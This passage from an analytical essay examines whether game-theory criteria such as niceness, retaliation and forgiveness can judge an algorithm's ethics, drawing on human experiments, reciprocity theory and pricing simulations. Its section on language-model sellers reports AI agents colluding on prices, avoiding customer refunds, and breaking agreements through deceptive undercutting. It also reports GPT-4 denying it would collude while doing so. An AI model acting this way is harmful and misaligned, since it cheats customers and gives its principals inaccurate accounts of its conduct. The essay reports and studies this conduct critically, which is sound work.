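The two algorithms in the 2017 proposal had already played against people, with opposite results. Hilbe and colleagues recruited 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against the extortionate algorithm, the generous algorithm, or a milder version of either. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had.

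The generous programs, strong and mild versions combined, earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and in 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 to 76 per cent. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose only from about 30 to 40 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. By the end, a third of the people facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

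This refusal cost them money, since steady cooperation was the most profitable reply to all four programs. Against the extortionate algorithm, a person who cooperated 10 per cent less lost about 0.11 points a round and took about 0.29 points from the program. Hilbe and colleagues interpreted this as costly punishment. Over half the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. (People's resentment of unequal splits has a large literature of its own.)

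Wang and colleagues suspected that two features of this experiment had worked against extortion. The students might have thought their opponent was a person, and 60 rounds might have been too few to learn how a partly random opponent responds. In 2016 they varied both features with 256 students at Zhejiang University, 32 in each of eight groups. They told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent.

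| Rounds | What the students knew | Which algorithm earned more |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | A fixed opponent | Generous |
| 60 | A fixed computer program | No significant difference |
| 500 | A fixed opponent | Generous |
| 500 | A fixed computer program | Extortionate, 2.943 points a round to 2.263 |

Extortion won only when the students knew they faced a machine and had 500 rounds to learn. In that condition, their cooperation with the extortionate algorithm rose from 56 per cent of the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent of the last hundred. Over the whole game they cooperated with the two algorithms about equally, 68 per cent of the time with the extortionate one and 65 per cent with the generous one. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3 points a round, the score for mutual cooperation.

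Longer games alone didn't help extortion. Students who had not been told about the program cooperated less with the extortionate algorithm over the 500 rounds, so longer experience seems to have strengthened their resistance. Knowing about the program wasn't enough either, since in the 60-round games it removed generosity's lead but didn't put extortion ahead.

Knowing that the opponent is a machine might matter for at least two reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. But players told that they face "a fixed computer program" also learn that they cannot teach their opponent a lesson, whereas "a fixed opponent" could simply mean that they will face the same person throughout. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would react the same way to a human with a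 fixed strategy. If the second explanation is right, people may resist software more when they believe it can learn from them.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the 2014 data and favoured fairness as the explanation. A learner who cares only about money should learn to cooperate with both algorithms. The students cooperated about 31 per cent of the time at first. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous algorithm but only 33 per cent with the extortionate one. A simulated learner that tried to keep the two scores close as well as raise its own reproduced this failure to cooperate fully with the extortionate algorithm, but a simulated selfish learner did not.

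### What the partners earned

All these comparisons rank the algorithms by their own scores. Since each algorithm ties its partner's score to its own, the payoff lines make it possible to work out what the people playing against them earned. For the 500-round games with a known machine, the arithmetic is:

partner of the extortionate algorithm: 1 + (2.943 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.65

partner of the generous algorithm: 3 − (3 − 2.263)/3 ≈ 2.75

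The program earned 0.68 points a round more under extortion than under generosity, while the person earned 1.11 points less. Together they earned about 4.59 points a round under extortion and 5.02 under generosity.

The students' pay in the 2014 experiment allows a similar calculation. Those who faced the extortionate algorithm received €17.65 on average, and those who faced the generous one received €26.78. Both figures include €10 for turning up. Each point was worth 10 cents, so over 60 rounds the two groups earned about 1.28 and 2.80 points a round.

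Of the two algorithms, the one that scored higher in the first experiment scored lower in the second. Their partners earned far more with the generous algorithm in both experiments, so partners' earnings were the more consistent measure of which algorithm treated people better.

The partner's score cannot be the only standard either. Always Cooperate gives a partner who always defects 5 points a round, more than any partner averages against the generous algorithm over a long game, and few people would call that the best conduct. But the partner's score does at least measure an effect on the other party.

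### When people gain by outscoring each other

Programs with fixed rules cannot adapt when a partner resists. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, tested whether people would extort each other. They paired 102 biology students for 49 rounds. Fifteen pairs played an ordinary game. In 18 pairs, they offered one randomly chosen player a €10 bonus for earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. In the other 18, either player could win the bonus.

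The bonus was large compared with the roughly €9 that players earned from 49 rounds when it was on offer. Cooperation fell from 55 per cent in the ordinary game to 35 per cent with either form of bonus, and mutual defection rose from 24 per cent of rounds to about 45 per cent. Average earnings, excluding the bonus, fell from 2.31 points a round to about 1.9.

Of the 18 players who alone could win the bonus, ten won it. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players whom Becks and Milinski classed as extortionate did not become more cooperative in response. These players earned less from the game than the generous players in the ordinary condition, and earned more only when the bonus was included. With no bonus, the researchers found generous play and no sign of extortion.

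Becks and Milinski classed players as extortionate partly because they earned at least 10 per cent more than their partners, so the experiment is better evidence of the effects of outscoring a partner than of the deliberate use of a strategy. They note that the behaviour was not extortion in the strict sense. Still, the change in incentives made Axelrod's advice against envy bad advice for anyone who wanted to leave with the most money. The researchers compare the bonus to a promotion that only one of two colleagues can get.

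The players also rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players an average of 2.0, and gave extortionate players 5.1 when only one player could win the bonus. Nobody in these experiments could leave mid-game and find another partner. Wang and colleagues likewise observed that people cannot avoid extortion unless they have some way out, so extortion might well do worse in a market where customers can switch.

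### Success as evidence of ethics

Success could be evidence of ethical conduct without making the conduct ethical, but only if agents that treat others well succeed more often than agents that treat them badly. In the 2014 experiment they did, because the programs needed people's cooperation to score well, and people withheld it from programs that took too much. Retaliation had a similar effect in Axelrod's tournaments.

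McAvoy and colleagues give a more general argument for the link. They simulated players who repeatedly adjust their strategies, in a version of the game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. When both players cared only about their own scores, they reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs. When one player instead tried to raise the pair's total while the scores were close, and to narrow the gap when they were not, most pairs ended up cooperating. In a simulated population, this way of learning displaced the selfish one if players had at least about 60 chances to adjust before anyone compared results, but selfish learning won if they had fewer than about 20.

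The rule needed both of its aims, a high total score and equal scores. A player who cared only about the total cooperated even with a selfish partner who defected, and a player who cared only about equality got equal but low scores. This supports the idea that regard for others can benefit a player in the long run. It gives less support to the four properties, because a player who follows the rule constantly compares scores, which Axelrod advised against, though the purpose is to close the gap rather than get ahead.

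Whether the four properties lead to success depends on the other party's ability to punish bad treatment. In very short matches there was no time to do so, and defectors led. The trained strategies exploited weak opponents, which could do little about it. The Southampton team's sacrificed members did not retaliate against the teammates that exploited them. The students who knew they faced a machine gradually stopped resisting, and extortion became profitable. A high score is therefore least informative about ethics when the people affected cannot retaliate, do not realise what is happening or have given up objecting, which is also when they most need an ethical standard.

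In the 500-round games, which algorithm earned more depended on one sentence in the students' instructions that could not have changed how ethical either algorithm was.

Success does show whether an agent can behave well and remain viable. This matters to people who write standards, because a standard that drove every firm that followed it out of business would not protect anyone for long. The results from Zhejiang are discouraging. In long dealings with people who knew they were facing a machine, the generous algorithm earned 23 per cent less than the extortionate one. Many companies now offer their customers dealings of this kind, and Wang and colleagues expected that firms might use such strategies to increase their profits. A company that adopted the generous algorithm would be giving up that income for the sake of its customers, and its competitors would have no commercial reason to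 do the same.

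## Reciprocity and the people outside it

In the experiments with the extortionate and generous algorithms, only the students who played had anything at stake. Most dealings outside a laboratory also affect people who take no part in them, and some of those people can neither reward good treatment nor punish bad. This is a problem for reciprocity, the practice of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which is part of most of Axelrod's advice. Several philosophers and biologists have treated reciprocity as the basis of morality. If they are right, an examiner who finds reciprocity in an algorithm has found the basis of morality there as well as a good way to score points.

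### Niceness, altruism, the golden rule and fair exchange

Always Cooperate is nice but does not reciprocate. A strategy can also reciprocate without being nice. If Tit for Tat opened with a defection, it would still copy every move its partner made, but two copies of it would defect against each other forever.

Altruism is behaviour in which the agent loses something and others benefit. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, points out that the word describes only a pattern of behaviour, so even bees can be altruistic. Reciprocity usually benefits the agent too. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, discusses the biologist Robert Trivers's idea of "reciprocal altruism", in which two individuals take turns to help each other. If the giver loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3, each is 2 points better off after both have had a turn. Someone who helps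 a stranger she will never meet again is altruistic without reciprocating.

The golden rule is to treat others as one would wish to be treated. It depends on what a person would want, whereas reciprocity depends on what the other party has done. The golden rule therefore does not permit a trader to cheat a supplier who has just cheated her.

Whether an exchange is fair depends on its terms, but Tit for Tat responds only to the other player's moves, not to how the points are divided. If mutual cooperation brought one player 9 points a round and the other 2, while mutual defection brought each of them 1, two Tit for Tat players would go on cooperating indefinitely.

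### The argument from mutual advantage

The main attraction of reciprocity is that it gives selfish people a reason to behave well. Volkov finds the idea in David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who held that the rules of justice are conventions under which people do their share in an enterprise that benefits them all. Sigmund gives a version for populations of simple programs. Suppose that most of them always defect and a few play Tit for Tat. The Tit for Tat players lose a little to each defector but gain a lot from one another, and their numbers grow once their share of the population exceeds

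*c*(1 − *w*) / *w*(*b* − *c*),

where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* the benefit to the receiver and *w* the chance of another round. If helping costs 1 point and brings 3, and *w* is 0.9, the threshold is below 6 per cent.

This calculation depends on repeated dealings, but people often behave well without them. Volkov's example is a customer in an unfamiliar café who pays for a meal although running away would be more profitable. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to explain such honesty in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He supposed that people meet once, want to do well for themselves, and choose between two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever defecting benefits her. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate with her, and defects otherwise.

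The argument turns on how well people can read each other. Gauthier thought that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but sometimes get it wrong. Suppose that constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he deceives and exploits her with probability *q*. With Axelrod's points, their average scores are

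constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

Each begins with the 1 point for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation adds 2 points to that, falling victim to a defector takes away 1, and exploiting a cooperator adds 4. The constrained maximisers do better if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/2*r*.

If constrained maximisers make up half the population, their chance of recognising each other must be more than 2.5 times the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives them. If they make up only a tenth, it must be more than 6.5 times that chance.

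Gauthier concluded that a rational person would become a constrained maximiser, and would then be rational to keep her word even when breaking it would benefit her more. Both steps are open to dispute. A convincing fraud raises *q*, so a person might do better still by only learning to look trustworthy. Critics such as Derek Parfit also replied that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. Even so, Gauthier offers a reason to cooperate in a single encounter, which Axelrod's tournaments do not. He also links good behaviour to whether an agent treats cooperators and defectors differently, which an examiner can look for.

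Peter Danielson built agents of this kind in *Artificial Morality* (1992). Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, credit him with coining the term "artificial morality" and with one of the first uses of computer simulation in ethics. His programs could examine one another's decision rules before they moved. One of them cooperated with every agent that would cooperate with it, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperated only with agents that made their own cooperation depend on it, and defected against agents that cooperated with everyone. Under Axelrod's payoffs, it gets 5 points from an unconditional cooperator instead of 3. Danielson argued that the reciprocal cooperator was the better design.

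Exploiting unconditional cooperators can be defended on grounds other than greed. Sigmund notes that Always Cooperate can spread by chance through a population of Tit for Tat players, since they treat it no worse than they treat each other, and defectors can then easily prey on the unconditional cooperators. But most people would say it is wrong to take advantage of somebody because she is kind to everyone, which is what a strictly reciprocating agent does when it can see who will never retaliate.

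### People who can return nothing

Babies, laboratory mice and people who will be born in three hundred years cannot return our favours. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume had imagined a similar case, in which reasoning creatures are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not apply.

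Reciprocity arguably covers some of these cases. Most infants grow up, and parents may hope for their help in old age. Gauthier argued that because generations overlap, each can cooperate with the next, in a chain that extends to people whom nobody now alive will meet. But an infant with a fatal illness will never repay anyone, and a chain of bargains protects distant people only if somebody along it cares what happens to them. For example, a generation that buries waste in containers that leak after three centuries saves money without harming anyone it will ever deal with.

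A more basic difficulty is that every player in a prisoner's dilemma has a move, so the record of a game cannot show how a program treats someone who is affected by its actions but cannot respond. A program that controls the ventilation in a poultry shed could play flawless Tit for Tat against an examiner, who would learn nothing about how it treats the hens.

### Indirect reciprocity and the leading eight

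A defender of reciprocity can reply that somebody other than the person helped may return the favour. Under indirect reciprocity, people who help others gain a good reputation, and third parties help them because of it. Neighbours may repay somebody who cares for a sick child, for example, even if the child never can. Sigmund credits the biologist Richard Alexander with suggesting that all moral systems rest on indirect reciprocity.

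For this to work, people need a rule for revising reputations. The simplest rule counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. Under that rule, however, a person who refuses to help a known cheat damages her own reputation.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for better rules in *How should we define goodness?* (2004). In their model everyone has either good or bad standing, and one person can give up some of her own payoff to help another. Onlookers then give the potential helper a new standing, which may depend on what she did and on the previous standing of both people. This makes eight situations to judge, and so 2⁸ = 256 rules of judgement. The decision to help can depend on the two standings, which allows 16 rules of action. Of the 4,096 combinations, Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight that kept cooperation high despite occasional errors and that no other rule of action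 could displace. These became known as the leading eight.

| Potential helper's standing | Other person's standing | New standing if she helps | New standing if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

The norms differ only in the three cells marked "varies", and two possibilities for each cell make eight norms. All eight treat refusing to help someone in good standing as bad, but let a person in good standing refuse to help someone in bad standing and stay good. A defection can therefore be good or bad depending on the recipient's standing, so an examiner needs to know that standing as well as the moves.

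Standing matters even in a two-player game. Sigmund describes Contrite Tit for Tat, a strategy that keeps track of both players' standing. A player using it who defects by mistake falls into bad standing, accepts one defection in return and keeps cooperating. Both players are then in good standing again. Under ordinary Tit for Tat, the player would answer the partner's defection with another, even though the partner had done nothing wrong by these rules.

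Niceness is a poor test of conduct towards known wrongdoers for the same reason. Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace has taken goods from ten sellers without paying, and an eleventh seller refuses to deal with him. She has defected first, so she is not nice in Axelrod's sense. Yet if she is in good standing herself, her refusal is good under all eight norms, and most people would agree. But she has to be right about him. Sigmund points out that Contrite Tit for Tat copes badly with errors of perception, because two players who each believe the other is in bad standing keep punishing each other in good faith. Reputations can also reflect malice, or a majority's habit of mistreating a minority. A nice player would at least not defect against a newcomer because of rumours.

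Indirect reciprocity helps the sick child only if onlookers already regard the child as in good standing, because then a person who neglects the child loses her own standing. If onlookers give animals no standing, she can neglect an animal without losing hers. The norms in the table would sustain cooperation among the onlookers in either case, so they cannot be used to decide who ought to have standing.

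### Sellers who cooperate at their customers' expense

Customers have money to offer, so they are not outside reciprocity in the way that infants are, but they can still lose from other people's cooperation. The best-studied case involves pricing algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two of them sell competing products in a simulated market. In each period both algorithms set a price, and customers bought one product, the other or neither. The share of customers who bought the first product, at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, was

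e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

Each unit cost its seller 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

Choosing between these two prices is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula gives the following profits per 100 potential customers. Each cell shows the profit of the seller whose price is on the left.

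| | Other seller charges 1.92 | Other seller charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92 (cooperate)** | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| **Charge 1.47 (defect)** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

A seller helps the other by keeping its price high and withholds that help by cutting it. In this model, customers' total gain, meaning the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay for it, is 71.5 if both sellers charge the competitive price and 32.7 if both charge the monopoly price. When the sellers cooperate by charging the monopoly price, they gain 22.9 between them, their customers lose 38.8, and about 21 fewer people in every hundred buy anything.

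Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each action will eventually bring in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the last period. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period it revised the entry it had just used:

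new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this period + *δ* × best estimate for the new situation)

In the version the researchers studied most closely, the weight on new information, *α*, was 0.15, and the weight on later profits, *δ*, was 0.95. Each algorithm at first picked its prices at random in order to learn, then relied more and more on its estimates. The chance of a random price fell to about 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and below 2 per cent after a million. A session ended once both algorithms' preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 periods.

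Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers earned an average of 85 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist could have made compared with competitive sellers. The average stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and exploration. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own rule. The rival cut its price in response. When both had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. The two algorithms then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable for the algorithm that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. When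 the starting price was 1.78, that algorithm lost 3 to 4 per cent of its total profit, with later profits discounted.

These sellers do well on Axelrod's properties. In 64 per cent of the sessions they settled on constant prices, so neither undercut the other unless the researchers forced it to. They retaliated against a price cut and then went back to cooperating. Calvano and colleagues never found sellers that, like Grudger, retaliated for good by keeping prices low. When one seller had lower costs, the other gained disproportionately from cooperation, which would be unexpected if each were trying to come out ahead.

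Economists define collusion partly by reciprocity. High prices count as collusion only if there is also what Joseph Harrington, quoted by Calvano and colleagues, calls "a reward-punishment scheme". To a competition authority, a rival's response to a price cut is therefore evidence of misconduct. On the 2017 checklist, the same response would count as retaliation, and the return to high prices as forgiveness. In a second article, *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note that collusion is unlawful in almost all countries, but warn that algorithms may let firms collude lawfully.

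The problem also arises outside markets. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the accomplices who cooperate with each other are hiding a crime. Two officials who overlook each other's false expense claims are also cooperating, as were the Southampton entries that gave up their own points to raise their teammates' scores.

### Whether the algorithms had simply failed to learn

High prices can also arise when programs fail to find the most profitable action, which some economists call "collusion by mistake". In an earlier study of Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that programs with no memory of past moves restricted supply, and so raised prices, even more than programs with a memory did. A program without memory cannot punish anyone, so these programs had probably failed in this way. If the sellers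 in the 2020 experiment had the same fault, their customers would still overpay, but reciprocity would not be the cause.

Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing two things reciprocity needs, weight on later profits and memory. When they reduced the weight on later profits to 0.35, the sellers' extra profit fell from 85 to 16 per cent of the maximum. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Sellers without memory also made little extra profit. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not happen if prices were only drifting back to their usual level.

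This answer is good but leaves some doubt. Each algorithm's behaviour was exactly the best reply to the other's in only about half of the sessions, although the average loss from imperfect play was just 0.2 per cent. When the researchers reduced the weight on later profits still further, the extra profit rose again slightly, which they attributed to a side effect on learning. When a firm entered and left the market at random, punishments were mild and many price cuts were profitable. Imperfect learning may well explain part of the high prices, but it is much harder to see how it could explain the punishments in the basic two-seller market.

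With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices began to rise much earlier, and that firms could do some of the training before putting an algorithm to work.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the delay because they are already trained on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 act as sellers in nearly the same simulated market for 300 periods at a time. Each seller received the past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for the next period, and set a price. The sellers could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

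The researchers tried two wordings, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine profit. In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first wording, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

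The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than for Q-learning. With the first wording, a seller whose rival had cut its price by 10 cents cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period, on average. With the second wording, the response was about 0.2 cents, which could more easily be due to chance. These are correlations from ordinary play, since the researchers did not force a price cut. They did replace some sellers' written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The risk of a price war, as described in the plans, therefore seems to have kept prices up, but it accounts for only part of the effect. Prices above the monopoly level hurt the sellers as well as the customers, which suggests that some of the rest was poor judgement.

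Fish and colleagues report similar results with GPT-5.2, a later model. When they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. A merchant who trusted that reply could collude without intending to. This risk is a strong argument for testing what such systems do, whatever one thinks of the four properties.

Sellers can also cooperate by avoiding competition with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that could supply several goods divided the market between them.

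Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, gives models more freedom. In its test, as described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Other versions have several sellers, who can write to one another. Andon Labs tells the models to achieve the largest possible bank balance by whatever means, which comes closer to inviting misconduct than the instructions Fish and colleagues used.

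In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, an unofficial site for users of Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model also avoided refunding customers. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

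Some of these sellers broke agreements with their partners. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times (2026).

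Sol's one-penny price cut was a dishonest defection against its partners, but it also lowered the price for customers. Refusing to collude raises the same difficulty without the dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Opus 4.8 declining to raise prices with a rival because this was "risky and probably against the rules". A seller that keeps its prices competitive while its rivals try to raise theirs is defecting in the game among sellers, and an examiner who looked only at that game would rate it below the sellers that formed a cartel.

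### Counting customers as players

One can reply that the examiner has left out some of the players. Customers pay for what they get, so on Gauthier's theory they could be parties to the bargain, and an arrangement between the sellers alone would then cheat them. This seems right, but including customers changes the test considerably.

A seller who charges the monopoly price of 1.92 cooperates with its rival and defects on its customers, and a seller who charges the competitive price of 1.47 does the reverse. If rivals and customers both count as partners, neither price is nice to everyone. The examiner could instead add up everybody's gains, which in the simulated market come to about 116 when both sellers charge the competitive price and about 100 when both charge the monopoly price. The competitive price is better by this standard, but the standard is utilitarian and does not use Axelrod's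 properties.

The examiner would also have to decide what sellers owe their customers. Any price above cost takes something from customers, but sellers make no profit if they charge only what the product costs them. The competitive price is a reasonable benchmark because the sellers would charge it if neither could count on the other's restraint. Someone defending the sellers might instead compare the customers' position with having no product at all. On that comparison, even the monopoly price wrongs nobody, because it leaves customers 32.7 better off.

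Customers also can't easily defend themselves by playing Tit for Tat. A customer who would pay up to 2.30 for a product but refuses to buy it at 1.92 gives up a gain of 0.38 to cost the seller 0.92, a loss that a firm with thousands of customers won't notice. Retaliation works between two sellers because each is large enough to noticeably reduce the other's profit.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its industry, which nobody can do with a human manager. The examiner could then force a price cut, as the researchers did, and watch the response, but would need the algorithm's actual rivals. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the maximum, so a short test against an unfamiliar opponent would have made them look almost competitive.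 The extra profit then rose again, and the algorithms settled down in less than a tenth of the time they had first needed.

The examiner has to know what the cooperation is about. Reversing the marks, so that every seller that cooperates with a rival fails, would fail two airlines that tell each other about a faulty part, even though this benefits their passengers. It could also pass a firm that cuts its prices below cost to ruin a competitor and raises them afterwards.

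Testing how an algorithm treats people and animals that have no move at all requires a different kind of test. The simulation by Hegde and colleagues contains one possible ingredient. Its agents mostly play a form of the prisoner's dilemma, but 5 per cent of the time an agent can instead give a neighbour 20 units or steal 20 from it, and the neighbour cannot respond in that round. Most of the population then hears about it. Agents that usually stole were richer at first. They were poorer in the long run only because other agents heard about the thefts and cooperated less with them. To test how an agent would treat a baby or a hen, an examiner would have to decide beforehand what counts as taking from a hen, and then include rounds in which the agent could take from someone who cannot respond and whom no other player will defend.

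## Retaliation and forgiveness

An algorithm that never retaliates in the prisoner's dilemma fails one of the four criteria in the 2017 proposal, and one that never forgives fails another. These two criteria limit each other, so anyone who writes a standard has to decide how much retaliation and how much forgiveness an ethical agent needs.

### Why an ethical agent should retaliate

Few lists of virtues include retaliation, and some moral teachers have forbidden it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates argues that nobody should return a wrong for a wrong, no matter what he has suffered. The Sermon on the Mount tells people to turn the other cheek. Always Cooperate comes close to that ideal and fails the retaliation criterion. Tit for Tat passes it, but *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that some experts question both the strategy's morality and its success.

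Part of the conflict depends on what defecting stands for. It may only mean withholding help, such as no longer lending tools to a neighbour who never returns them. That arguably does him no wrong, and Socrates could have done the same. But if defecting means cutting off the neighbour's water, the criterion requires something many people would refuse to do on principle.

The main argument for retaliation is that it deters exploitation. A player who always defects against Always Cooperate gets 5 points a round and has no reason to stop. Axelrod proved that a nice strategy must react to the other player's first defection to be collectively stable, meaning that no strategy can earn more against it than it earns against itself.

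That gives an agent a self-interested reason to retaliate. It has a duty to retaliate only if other people suffer when it does not. Suppose that some players use Tit for Tat and others always cooperate, and that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Someone who defects in every round gets 14 points against a Tit for Tat player and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, while someone who always cooperates gets 30 against either. Constant defection therefore scores more than cooperation only if more than four ninths of the players are unconditional cooperators, so a few of them seem harmless.

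But a cleverer player could defect once to find out whom she is facing, much as TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament. She defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and watches what her partner does. If her partner is playing Tit for Tat, she keeps cooperating and gets 29.3 points, only 0.7 less than if she had never defected. If her partner cooperates unconditionally, she defects from the third round on and gets 48.2. On average, she scores more this way than by never defecting once unconditional cooperators make up about 4 per cent of the players, but each Tit for Tat player she tries it on loses 1.2 points. An agent that never retaliates can therefore make things worse for other people, even if it is willing to bear its own losses.

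A person who does not retaliate gives up only what is hers, but a program that buys supplies for a hospital spends the hospital's money. If it keeps paying a supplier who delivers half of every order, the hospital bears the loss. This gives some agents a good reason to resist exploitation, but the program's duty is to the hospital, and it could also meet that duty by reporting the supplier to the hospital's managers. The game has no move for complaining, so a test based on it would give the same mark to a program that would complain and one that would put up with anything.

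### Self-defence, punishment and revenge

People judge a hostile response by its aim, its proportion to the offence and the authority of whoever makes it. Self-defence aims to stop harm. It needs no official authority, but it may use no more force than necessary and must end when the threat does. Punishment answers a past wrong and should match its seriousness, and usually only someone in a suitable position, such as a judge or a parent, may impose it. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that retribution is limited by the seriousness of the wrong, whereas revenge need have no limit. He added that revenge is personal and that the avenger takes pleasure in the offender's suffering.

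Retaliation in Axelrod's sense covers several kinds of response. Suppose that a partner defects once on a Tit for Tat player and then goes back to cooperating. In the round of the defection, the Tit for Tat player gets 3 points fewer than it would from mutual cooperation, and the partner gets 2 more. Tit for Tat defects in the next round, which reverses these effects, so each player has 5 points from the two rounds. This retaliation could be called a fitting punishment, revenge in kind or compensation. If the partner keeps defecting, it looks more like self-defence, because the Tit for Tat player gets 1 point a round by defecting and would get none by cooperating.

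Proportion is the easiest of the three marks to find in a record of moves, because an examiner can count the defections that follow each provocation. If a partner defects only in the tenth round of a 200-round game, Tit for Tat retaliates once, while Grudger retaliates in all 190 remaining rounds, which few people would call proportionate.

The aim of a defection is much harder to identify, because defecting always earns more in the current round, so greed, caution and anger can all lead to it. An experimenter could separate these motives by adding other moves. For example, a player who only wanted protection would be content to leave the game, while one who gave up points to reduce the partner's score would probably want to punish or take revenge.

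Neither player has authority over the other, so each judges its own case. This causes trouble when something goes wrong by accident and the players cannot agree on who started it.

### How one mistake starts a feud

Suppose that two Tit for Tat players, A and B, have been cooperating until noise turns A's move in round 2 into a defection.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
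| A | C (3) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) |
| B | C (3) | C (0) | D (5) | C (0) | D (5) |

After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Each later defection answers the one before it, as their rule requires, so neither player can end the feud without breaking the rule. According to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), the same thing happens if one player mistakes the other's cooperation for a defection, and the two then alternate until the next mistake.

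The next mistake may not help. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on. These mistakes are equally likely. A single mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection always leads to alternation, whereas only half of the mistakes during alternation lead back to each of the other two. In a long game with rare mistakes, the players therefore alternate half of the time, and spend a quarter of it in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average score is

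¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

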